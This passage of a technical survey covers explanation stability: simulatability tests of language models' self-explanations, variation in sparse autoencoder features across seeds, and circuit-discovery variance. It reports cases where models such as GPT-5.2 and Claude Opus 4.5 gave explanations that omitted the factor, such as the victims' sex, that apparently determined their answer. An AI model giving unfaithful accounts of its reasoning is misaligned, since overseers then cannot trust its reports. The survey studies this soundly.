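A monotonicity rule, such as one requiring that predicted risk never fall as missed payments rise, would probably make the direction of attributions more stable. If SHAP compares an applicant with a single reference person who has fewer missed payments, the rule ensures that the attribution for missed payments is never negative, even after retraining. Retraining could still change whether missed payments are the main reason for the prediction.

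Other constraints move the model out of the original Rashomon set. Private training often lowers accuracy, and so did the fairness constraint in Anderson and Visweswaran's infection data. The new models may agree with one another more or less than the old ones did, and the size of the original set cannot be used to predict which.

Two constraints can also interfere with each other. Suppose a fairness method gives a record from a small group a weight of 2, the record's gradient has a length of 3, and the clipping limit is 1. The weight raises the length to 6, but clipping cuts it to 1, as it would have without the weight. Applying the weight after clipping would preserve its effect, but the record could then move the model twice as far, so the same privacy guarantee would require twice as much noise. The developers would have to accept either a weaker fairness correction or a noisier model,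 and the extra noise could make explanations less stable for everyone.

### Which combinations researchers have tested

A factorial experiment on two constraints tests a model with neither, with each alone, and with both. Only one of the studies above ran such an experiment and also measured explanations.

| Constraints | Study | Neither, each alone and both? | Explanations measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
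| Differential privacy and federated learning | Saifullah and colleagues | Yes, with one model per setting | Yes |
| Outcome fairness and equal explanation stability | Popoola and Sheppard | No, only both together against other methods | Yes |
| Sparsity and accuracy limits, with the resulting range of fairness | Langlade and colleagues | Several levels of each limit | No |

None of these works measures explanations from models that combine differential privacy with a fairness constraint or a sparsity limit. They also don't impose monotonicity, so they provide no experimental evidence of how it would affect explanations of a regulated credit model.

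Researchers could extend the retraining experiment described above for fairness constraints to all four combinations of privacy and fairness. If r is the average rank correlation between the explanations of models in one setting, the interaction is

(r_both − r_private) − (r_fair − r_neither)

If the correlations were 0.90 with neither constraint, 0.85 with fairness, 0.60 with privacy and 0.50 with both, the interaction would be −0.10 − (−0.05) = −0.05. Fairness would then reduce retraining stability twice as much in a private model as in an ordinary one. This interaction can't be calculated from the ranks that Saifullah and colleagues report, because ranks show which setting did better but not by how much.

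## Language models explaining their own answers

A language model can explain its own answers in words. For example, it might refuse a loan and say that the applicant's savings were too low for a loan of that size. Such an explanation contains no attributions to compare. Two explanations may also give the same reason in different words, or mention different reasons from a longer list. Researchers therefore test for counterfactual simulatability, which is whether an explanation helps an observer predict how the model will answer a related question.

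### How the test works

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used the test on 18 language models. One of their examples asks whether an employee is likely to leave a company soon:

1. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 read about a woman aged 31 to 40 with a bachelor's degree, an entry-level sales job and a monthly salary below $3,000. She had been at the company for at most two years.
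2. It answered that she would leave, and gave her short time at the company as the strongest reason.
3. The researchers changed two details. The woman now had a postgraduate degree and had been there for three to five years.
4. Other language models, the predictors, guessed GPT-5.2's answer to the altered question. Each saw the original question and answer, and guessed once without the explanation and once with it.
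5. GPT-5.2 answered the altered question, so the researchers could check the guesses.

GPT-5.2 answered that this woman would stay, and all five predictors guessed correctly when they had the explanation.

The score is the normalized simulatability gain:

NSG = (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

Here a₀ is the predictors' accuracy without explanations and a₁ is their accuracy with them. For GPT-5.2, these were 72.5% and 82.05%. The error rate fell from 27.5% to 17.95%, so the score is 9.55/27.5, or 34.7%. A score of 0 means the explanations left accuracy unchanged, and a negative score means they lowered it. The score is a net figure, so explanations that correct ten wrong guesses and cause no new errors score the same as explanations that correct fifteen and cause five.

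The result depends on how the researchers alter the questions. If they change too much, the predictor needs knowledge that the explanation doesn't cover. If they change one detail without regard to the others, they can create impossible cases, such as a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. Mayne and colleagues instead searched six public datasets for pairs of records that differed in at most two features. The datasets cover heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, bank marketing and employee turnover. A seventh set contains dilemmas for self-driving cars. They used 1,000 pairs from each.

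### How much explanations help

Explanations from all 18 models helped on average, with scores from 11.0% to 36.5%. The table gives the scores for six of the models. An explanation counts as highly misleading if all five predictors guessed wrong after reading it.

| Model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | NSG | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
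| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The scores rose steadily with model size in the Qwen 3 family, but not among the commercial models. Gemma 3 4B, one of the smaller models, had the highest score of all.

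The score also depends on the predictor. Explanations reduced errors by about a third for the three weaker predictors and by slightly less than a quarter for the two stronger ones, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, though the stronger ones were tested on fewer pairs. Strong predictors are already better at predicting a model's answers without an explanation, so the explanation helps them less.

The type of question mattered even more. The average score was 42.8% for diabetes but 6.0% for the self-driving car dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of five predictors. After further training, the explanations were confident and specific but often wrong, and they helped weak predictors but hurt strong ones. The study's different mix of tasks may explain the contrast with Mayne and colleagues, according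 to the paper.

### Explanations that mislead

In one of the car dilemmas, a car with failed brakes can either continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose the barrier, and their explanations cited the principle that a car should not actively steer into people. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, both models chose to swerve. The victims' sex apparently determined their choices, but neither explanation gave it as a reason.

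In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000. Its explanation was mainly that she was an executive, and it didn't mention race or marital status. It gave the opposite answer for a Black, divorced woman with the same job.

This second example is not typical of the income data. Highly misleading explanations were about as common when race, sex or age changed as when they stayed the same, but about 1.5 times as common when education changed. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly have trouble describing how they use complicated, relevant features, and are not hiding social bias. The highly misleading category also includes questions that the predictors would have got wrong without an explanation.

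Some of the errors come from chance, because each model answered each question only once and might have answered differently on another try. To measure this, Mayne and colleagues sampled many answers from two models. An observer who always predicted the model's most likely answer would score 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Randomness in the answers therefore accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and about a seventh of Gemma's.

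### People are harder to help than models

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested people as well as language models, using yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Language models wrote some of the follow-up questions, and the researchers made others with four controlled edits: replacing a key term, changing a word such as "all" to "some", adding background facts, or reversing an assumption.

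Twenty-eight volunteers guessed GPT-4's answers, first without explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The accuracy gain is about 14 more correct answers out of roughly 700 guesses in each phase, which could easily be chance. Practice may also have raised their confidence, since the explanations came only in the second phase.

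The same study reports far larger gains for language models acting as judges, averaging about 30 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 for GPT-4.1. But the judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, and explanations made them decline less often. In one comparison, GPT-3.5 Turbo judged GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions that GPT-4 had written:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
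|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the judge guessed | 56.6% | 91.4% |
| Accuracy when it guessed | 84.3% | 88.2% |
| Accuracy, counting refusals as wrong | 47.6% | 80.7% |

People had to guess every time, whereas the judge could decline. If the judge had tossed a coin whenever it declined, its accuracy would have risen from 69% to 85%, a gain about half as large as the one reported. On questions that people also answered, the judges' guesses matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so a gain for a model judge is weak evidence of a gain for people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) adds that language models can make their predictions without using the explanation.

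### When the model alters the text itself

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked a model to classify a text, then to edit it as little as possible so that its own classification would change. The edit is the explanation, because it shows what would have to be different for the text to be classified differently. The same model then classified the edited text, with no outside observer, and the explanation counted as faithful if the label changed.

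They tested ten models on film reviews and on pairs of sentences, where the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. The table gives averages over three prompts.

| Task and model family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, LLaMA 3 (1B and 70B) | 4.2% | 89.3% |
| Film reviews, Qwen 2.5 (1.5B and 72B) | 12.4% | 87.3% |
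| Sentence pairs, LLaMA 3 | 19.8% | 88.5% |
| Sentence pairs, Qwen 2.5 | 51.4% | 93.6% |

However, a model can make a successful edit without knowledge of its own behaviour. If it turns a complaint about a dull film into praise, almost any competent classifier will change its label, including the model itself. Larger models are better at both writing and classifying, which could explain much of the trend. Each model classified only its own edits. Having other models classify them too would help to separate these skills from a model's knowledge of its own behaviour.

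The three prompts differed in how much help they gave the model. The basic prompt asked for an edit. The second kept the classification and the edit in one conversation. The third, the rationale-guided prompt, told the model to list the words behind its answer and then change only those words. This table averages the published results over all models and both tasks.

| Prompt | Edits that changed the label | Edits on words that people had marked as evidence |
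|---|---|---|
| Basic | 62% | 40% |
| One conversation | 65% | 43% |
| Rationale-guided | 63% | 46% |

Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that the rationale-guided prompt makes explanations look more convincing but less faithful. "Convincing" here means closer to human annotations and to the original text; the study did not ask readers whether the explanations persuaded them. The conclusion mostly holds when the prompt is compared with the single conversation, but the rationale-guided prompt was more faithful than the basic prompt in 11 of 20 settings. The conclusion fits the three largest Qwen models best, because their explanations were less faithful with the rationale-guided prompt than with the basic prompt on both tasks. For the 32B model on film reviews, success fell from 92.0% to 82.4%, while the share of edits on human-marked words rose from 42.5% to 60.2%.

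### Knowledge about the question

An explanation could help an observer by supplying facts about the question instead of describing the model. For example, an explanation that says new employees often leave would help predict any sensible model's answers. An explanation could also help by discouraging bad guesses. Without explanations, one predictor, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a change in 35.4% of the cases where the model kept its answer. Explanations cut this to 18.2%. If the models kept their answers in more than about 63% of pairs, that drop alone would account for the predictor's entire gain of 10.9 points.

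To control for both effects, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. In the example of the sales employee, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also answered that she would leave, but explained this mainly by her low salary for her age and education. In a version where she had a better degree and more time at the company, GPT-5.2 changed its answer but Sonnet did not. All five predictors predicted each model's answer correctly when they had that model's own explanation, but incorrectly when they had the other model's.

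On average, though, the swap made little difference. Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar swap in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, using three small models that answered questions about short passages. The first five rows of the table give the NSG from Mayne and colleagues, and the last three give the percentage-point increase in exactly correct predictions from Hong and Roth.

| Model explained | Own explanations | Other models' explanations | Share of the gain that remains |
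|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 92% |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.0 | 20.9 | 87% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.4 | 16.9 | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22.3 | 21.0 | 94% |

About nine tenths of the benefit is therefore not specific to the model. Not all of that share comes from general knowledge, since two models may use the same criteria, in which case one model's explanation would describe both. The remaining tenth is small but consistent, and Mayne and colleagues treat it as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves.

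The swap does not fully support that conclusion, because the other model was explaining its own answer and had no information about the model whose behaviour the predictors had to guess. If GPT-5.2 has learned that new employees tend to leave, that association would influence both its answers and its explanations, so the two would match even if it could not inspect its own reasoning. A stronger control would show an outside model many of GPT-5.2's answers and ask it to explain them.

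Hong and Roth also compared different forms of explanation. Some came from an attribution method related to SHAP, which picked out the most important sentence or word in the passage. Others were free-form rationales, written either step by step before the answer or as a short justification after it. GPT-5 mini was the judge, and these are the average gains over the three models:

| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions |
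|---|---|
| Step-by-step rationale | 21.5 points |
| Most important sentence | 13.8 |
| Most important sentence and word | 8.6 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.5 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | 2.1 |
| Most important word | −0.3 |

The ranking may reflect what the explanations reveal about the passage more than what they reveal about the models. Hong and Roth describe the judge as seeing the original input, but the prompts they print leave out the passage. A judge without the passage could learn facts about it from an explanation that quotes it. In one case, the judge guessed 1890 for a follow-up question about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. With the step-by-step rationale, which included the fact that the passage covers only an Office of Western Medicine, the judge correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

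Two other results limit this objection. For Llama, a randomly chosen sentence raised accuracy by only 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the sentence the attribution method selected. The researchers also trained a small model to imitate the larger ones, either from their answers alone or from their answers and explanations. At test time, it read the passage and received no explanation. Training on step-by-step rationales still improved its imitation of Llama by 15.3 points and of Mistral by 3.3, while training on attributions hardly helped. Missing facts can't explain those gains, but the rationales may simply have taught the small model to read more carefully.

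Step-by-step reasoning doesn't show an advantage in every study. Hong and Roth's January study found such reasoning slightly less useful than a justification written after the answer. Mayne and colleagues found that Qwen 3's explanations for users helped predictors more than its reasoning did, perhaps because the reasoning was over five times as long.

### Right predictions from a wrong explanation

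An explanation may not describe a model's computation even if only that model could have written it. Suppose a model predicts whether employees will leave using only how long they have been at the company, but its explanations cite their seniority. The two usually rise together. If both change in 80 out of 100 altered questions and only one changes in the other 20, an observer who trusts the explanation could predict the model's answer correctly 80 times. The explanation would score well even though it names a feature the model does not use.

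Real records make this problem harder to detect, because features that are correlated in life are also correlated in the test. Questions that vary one feature without the other would expose the error, but they might describe people who don't exist. Mayne and colleagues chose realistic cases, which suit a manager who wants to predict the model's answers about actual employees, but an auditor checking whether the model uses a particular feature needs artificial cases.

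Better questions can't fully remove the objection, because an explanation that predicts one model's answers would predict them equally well for a model that reaches the same answers in another way. None of the four studies controls for this possibility. Checking how a model reaches its answers requires evidence from inside the model. Hong and Roth state in their January study that an explanation can improve predictions without faithfully describing the model's decision process, and Kalyvas and colleagues also warn against treating edits as direct access to a model's reasoning.

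### Whether the reasons change between samples

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a second sample from a language model can change both the answer and the reasons. Rerunning SHAP, by contrast, leaves the prediction unchanged. The reasons should change when the answer does, so a fair measure of rerun stability would compare only the samples that give the same answer.

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) measures how much a model's explanations change by asking for exactly three ranked reasons, repeating the question, and calculating the share of the three positions where the text has changed. It does this both when the model can use its own words and when it must choose from fixed feature names. Fixed names prevent "low savings" and "little money saved" from counting as different reasons. The measure also counts changes in order, so if the first two reasons trade places,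 two of the three positions have changed even though the reasons are the same.

Rewording the request can also change the explanation. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) studied models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. When asked what would have to change for it to reverse a given prediction, a model often gave conflicting answers to different prompts, though some answers were very similar.

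*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found a related effect, in which irrelevant context can alter a model's reports about itself. Four models rated how unpleasant a task was while they worked on it, and could use a tool that had no effect on the task. After Claude Opus 4.5 used the tool, its average rating fell from 4.00 to 2.55 and stayed near that level for the next few steps. These ratings describe a supposed state rather than the reasons for an answer.

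Mayne and colleagues reworded their prompts for Qwen 3 32B, for example by addressing it as a cardiologist instead of a diagnosis assistant. The scores were 27.4%, 29.9% and 26.3%, with no significant difference. The explanations therefore remained about equally useful on average, but the model could have cited different reasons each time. None of the four main studies measured how often the stated reasons change between samples.

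A model's explanations can change often and still be true. If a model relies equally on three features and mentions two of them at random, two explanations will name the same pair only a third of the time, yet both will be true. Each explanation would be incomplete, so a reader could learn more from several.

Repeated sampling is also the only way to check some explanations. In one car dilemma where both outcomes killed five people, GPT-5.2 explained that its choice was arbitrary. If that was true, no observer could reliably predict its next answer, and a test based on a single answer could wrongly count the explanation as a failure.

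## Features and circuits found inside language models

A language model's own explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, so some researchers study its activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. They look for features, which are patterns that seem to represent something, such as a percent sign or legal language. They also look for circuits, which are sets of connections that seem to perform a task. If a second search of the same model finds different features or circuits, it is unclear which ones describe the model.

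### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes neurons hard to interpret one at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. These features are different from the input features of a credit model, because nobody chooses them in advance. For the activations h at one token (a word or part of a word), the SAE computes

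z = σ(W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec

Here z lists how active each feature is, and almost all its entries are zero. ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of h. Each feature has an encoder direction in W_enc, which determines when it becomes active, and a decoder direction in W_dec, which it adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² while the function σ or an extra penalty keeps z sparse. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest entries of z, while the older ReLU type is trained with a penalty on the sum of all entries.

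The features have no fixed order, so feature 12 in one dictionary may correspond to feature 9,000 in another. To match two dictionaries, researchers compute the cosine similarity between every pair of directions. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total. For example, suppose the similarities are:

| | Second run, feature 1 | Second run, feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
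| First run, feature 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| First run, feature 2 | 0.85 | 0.20 |

Pairing the two most similar features first would leave a pair with a similarity of 0.20, for a total of 1.10. The Hungarian algorithm returns the other assignment, which has a total of 1.65.

### Features that depend on the seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders (SAEs), with about 32,000 features each, on one layer of the small language model Pythia 160M. The SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in the seed for their initial weights, but they shared just 42% of their features. A feature counted as shared only if matching by encoder and matching by decoder both paired it with the same feature in the other SAE, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Two SAEs with 131,000 features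 each for Llama 3 8B shared only about 30%.

The language model here stays the same, unlike the credit models whose SHAP rankings changed after retraining, so the disagreement between SAEs is a lack of rerun stability. Paulo and Belrose attribute it to the training objective, which has many local optima. Larger SAEs agreed less, and longer training increased agreement. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

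A feature with a clear meaning in one run can be missing from the next. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when the feature was active. The feature matched to it in the second run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct activations accurately before its features have stabilized. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For the model Gemma-2-2B, the share of strictly matched features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, although reconstruction was close to the reference much earlier. Two SAEs trained on all 500 million tokens with different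 seeds would probably not match completely either, so 100% is not a realistic target.

### Unstable features in stable subspaces

If a second sparse autoencoder lacks a feature that the first one found, it may still have captured the same information. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that different runs often describe the same region of activation space with different axes.

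Suppose two features in the first run have directions a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1), and two in the second have b₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and b₂ = (0.71, −0.71). Both pairs span the same plane. The activation (3, 1) is 3a₁ + 1a₂ in the first run and 2.83b₁ + 1.41b₂ in the second. Both reconstructions are exact, but the features and their strengths differ.

The best matches between these axes have a cosine of 0.71, which barely passes the 0.7 threshold. With more dimensions, the match can be much worse. In four dimensions, the axes

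(½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, −½, −½, ½)

have a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with each of the original four. None would count as shared, although both sets span exactly the same space.

Sparsity sometimes determines the choice of axes. Representing the activation (3, 0) takes one feature from the first pair but two from the second, so training tends to produce the first pair if most activations lie along its axes. If the activations are spread over the plane, neither pair is clearly better, and the random seed can determine which pair training produces.

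Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Twenty of the features lay in a single plane, and these reappeared only about 25% of the time across runs, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run.

They also trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to its own, and unstable if at most 5% did. This test ignores the encoder, so it is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable. The unstable features tended to respond to surface details such as word fragments. Removing them barely affected the reconstruction, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable features.

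The type of SAE made a large difference to stability:

| Type of SAE | Average active features | Variance reconstructed | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU SAE was the most stable, but it left about one and a half times as much variance unexplained as the TopK SAE.

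In GPT-2, the main directions of the unstable features in one run also described the unstable features in other runs well. But these features span a large part of the space, and their effective dimension is 59 to 65% of the maximum. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of a direction's squared length on average, so only agreement well above that level is evidence of a shared subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that every unstable feature arises from a shared subspace.

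They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of those features were stable, although automatic explanations of them could still score highly. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), recommends reporting stability across seeds and treating an SAE's features as one valid approximate description. This advice seems right, because finding the same plane in every run does not show which pair of axes the model uses, if any.

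### What a weight penalty gains and costs

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried to make training settle on the same features by adding a penalty on large weights:

λ · (‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖²)

The language model experiments used TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M with three seeds. Every decoder direction had a fixed length, so the penalty affected only the encoder. The experiments also tested steering, which adds a feature's direction to the activations while the model generates text. Steering counted as successful if another language model judged that the text had moved towards the feature's concept.

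| | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Live features | 16,384 | 1,699 |
| Live features shared across seeds | under 2% | about 35% |
| Sampled features with a valid explanation | 300 of 300 | 185 of 300 |
| Successful steering attempts | 6.3% | 13.0% |

The penalty left about 90% of the dictionary unused, so the number of shared features rose less than the percentages suggest, from about 330 (2% of 16,384) to about 600 (35% of 1,699).

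The steering result also excludes the 115 sampled features without a valid explanation. If they had all failed on their three prompts, the success rate with the penalty would have been 72 out of 900 (8.0%), which is not clearly different from the 57 out of 900 without it.

Much of the benefit may come from the smaller dictionary. Paulo and Belrose had already found that smaller dictionaries agree more, and Jedryszek and Crook suspect, but did not test, that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would learn similar ones. A small, repeatable dictionary could suit someone who wants to steer a model, but it could omit a rare feature that a safety auditor needs.

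### How attribution patching finds a circuit

Researchers who look for circuits treat a language model as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and feedforward blocks, which process each token separately. An edge runs from one component to a later one that receives its output. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. A circuit is a small subset of a model's edges that researchers say performs a particular task.

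Activation patching measures what one edge contributes. For example, "The book on the table" calls for a singular verb and "The books on the table" for a plural one. The researcher runs the model on the first prompt, x, but replaces the signal on edge e with the signal it carries for the second prompt, x′. The edge's score is the change in the output Y, such as the model's preference for a singular verb:

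S(e) = Y(x, Mₑ(x′)) − Y(x, Mₑ(x))

Here Mₑ is the signal on the edge. Measuring this for every edge and example takes too many runs of a large model, so edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates it with a gradient:

S(e) ≈ (Mₑ(x′) − Mₑ(x)) · ∂Y/∂Mₑ

If the signal would fall from 2 to 0.5 and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated score is (0.5 − 2) × 0.4 = −0.6. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge for one pair of prompts. A more accurate version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts, as Integrated Gradients does. The researcher then averages the scores over many examples and keeps the edges with the largest absolute values.

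### How much circuits change with the examples

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026, first released in October 2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard tested how much EAP-IG circuits depend on the examples used to find them. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three tasks: choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, completing a year with a later one, and identifying who receives something in a short story.

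They varied the examples in three ways: they resampled the original examples with replacement to make 100 bootstrap datasets, generated fresh datasets, and paraphrased the prompts in every task except the verb task. They compared circuits by their Jaccard index, which is one minus the Jaccard distance, and measured faithfulness by circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

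| Change to the examples | Jaccard index | Circuit error | Jaccard index without verb task | Circuit error without verb task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.440 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Fresh datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrased prompts | not tested | not tested | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Circuit error is nearly the same for paraphrasing and fresh datasets when both averages exclude the verb task. The published average for paraphrasing is half that for fresh datasets, but it omits this task, on which the Llama circuits were wrong roughly three quarters of the time.

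The poor bootstrap results are harder to explain, because resampled and fresh datasets of the same size should vary by roughly similar amounts. Yet in the story task, the Llama circuits had errors of 0.66 to 0.69 with resampled data and 0.15 to 0.22 with fresh data. The original and fresh datasets probably differed in size or content, so the gap does not reflect sampling noise alone.

The scores themselves are noisy. Even with exact patching in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's score across examples was typically about half its mean. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If the two are equal, an average over 100 examples has a standard error of 10% of the mean, which is enough to reorder edges near the cut-off. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that circuits in vision models became steadily more stable as the number of examples grew.

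Changing the method can alter a circuit even more. For the year task, Méloux and colleagues found a circuit of 28 edges in the instruction-tuned Llama. When they changed how they combined the scores and what they substituted for the original signals, they found one with 10 edges. The reported Jaccard index of 0.086 implies that the two share three edges:

3 / (10 + 28 − 3) = 3/35 = 0.086

The circuits' difference in size explains part of the low score. Even if the larger circuit had contained all 10 edges of the smaller one, the index would have been only 10/28, or 0.36. The circuit errors were 0.20 and 0.19, so the two circuits matched the full model about equally often.

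Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of the eight combinations of model and task they published, only GPT-2 small on the verb task passed, and all of its circuits were identical.

### Prompt templates and a new way to score edges

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the variation in discovered circuits to mixing prompts with different wording. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompt templates formed two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges between groups.

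Mixing templates can make an averaged circuit unstable. Suppose one edge scores 1 on template A and 0 on template B, while another scores 0.5 on both. If a dataset contains 100 prompts drawn at random from the two templates, variation in the mix alone gives the first edge's average a standard error of 0.05, so either edge could rank higher. Finding a separate circuit for each template avoids this problem.

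Wu and colleagues also propose a new score called CEAP. Let aₖ be an edge's signal after k of K steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and gₖ the gradient at that point. The two methods compute:

EAP-IG: Σ gₖ · (a_K − a₀)/K

CEAP: Σ gₖ · (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

EAP-IG weights the gradients from all steps equally, while CEAP weights each gradient by how far the signal moves in that step. Suppose the signal goes from 0 to 0.9 and then to 1, with gradients of 2 and 0. EAP-IG gives a score of 1, and CEAP gives 1.8, which is the true change if the gradient is constant within each step.

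To test stability, Wu and colleagues drew four datasets of 1,000 prompts for each task and kept the templates separate. The overlap between circuits was generally higher with CEAP than with EAP-IG, or about the same. CEAP therefore reduces variation from resampling, but it doesn't make the circuits for different templates alike. Training models with fewer non-zero weights did not clearly solve that problem either. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in these models, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks.

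### Circuits certified against changes to the examples

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) use random deletion to find components that do not depend on a few examples. They delete each example with probability p, run any circuit-finding method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times with new deletions. They include a component (an edge or a node) if it appears with probability above a threshold τ, exclude it if it is absent with probability above τ, and otherwise abstain. Components they abstain on are also left out of the final circuit.

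These decisions come with a guarantee against r insertions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset, where r is the largest whole number that does not exceed

log(1.5 − τ) / log p

The formula comes from bounding how much the r changed examples can lower a component's inclusion probability. Random deletion removes all of them with probability pʳ, leaving only unchanged data, so they can lower the inclusion probability by at most 1 − pʳ. If the inclusion probability started above τ, it stays above one half as long as pʳ is at least 1.5 − τ.

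For images, Anani and colleagues used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, for which the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers one changed example. They report guarantees for up to 59 changes on larger datasets, but by the same formula these require deleting more than 98% of the examples in each run.

The researchers state that the certified circuit stays exactly the same within this limit, but the formula guarantees only that an included component cannot become one that most runs exclude, or the reverse. This guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence, because they estimate the probabilities from samples. For example, suppose a component appears in every run unless one particular new example is present. After someone adds that example, the component appears only in the 60% of runs where random deletion removes the example. Most runs still include the component, but it falls below the 95% threshold, so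 a newly computed certified circuit would leave it out.

On GPT-2 small, certified circuits needed 38 to 75% fewer edges than ordinary ones to reach the same perfect accuracy on three familiar tasks. The image results are less clear evidence of faithfulness to the model. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the full ResNet-101 model classified 7% of the images correctly, while its certified circuits classified 94% correctly, so the circuits disagreed with the model on at least 87% of the images. Anani and colleagues also tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always predicted that class would have scored 100%.

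*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead gives a guarantee about outputs. It uses a verification program to prove that a circuit's output scores stay close to the full model's when any values within a set range replace the signals outside the circuit. The table compares what the three approaches prove.

| Method | What can vary | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| CEAP | Nothing | If a function adds up separate branches, the branches with larger effects get larger scores |
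| Certified circuits | Up to r examples in the dataset | Most runs still include, or still exclude, each certified component |
| *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* | The values substituted outside the circuit | The circuit's output stays close to the model's |

None of these proofs guarantees that the circuit will stay the same when someone rewrites all the prompts.

### Whether different circuits can be equally faithful

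Two circuits with no edges in common can both reproduce a model's output perfectly. Suppose two edges carry signals a and b, both equal to 1 for the clean prompt and 0 for the corrupted one, and the output is the smaller of 1 and a + b. The full model outputs 1 on the clean prompt, and so does a circuit with only the first edge or only the second. These two circuits have a Jaccard index of 0 even though both have zero circuit error.

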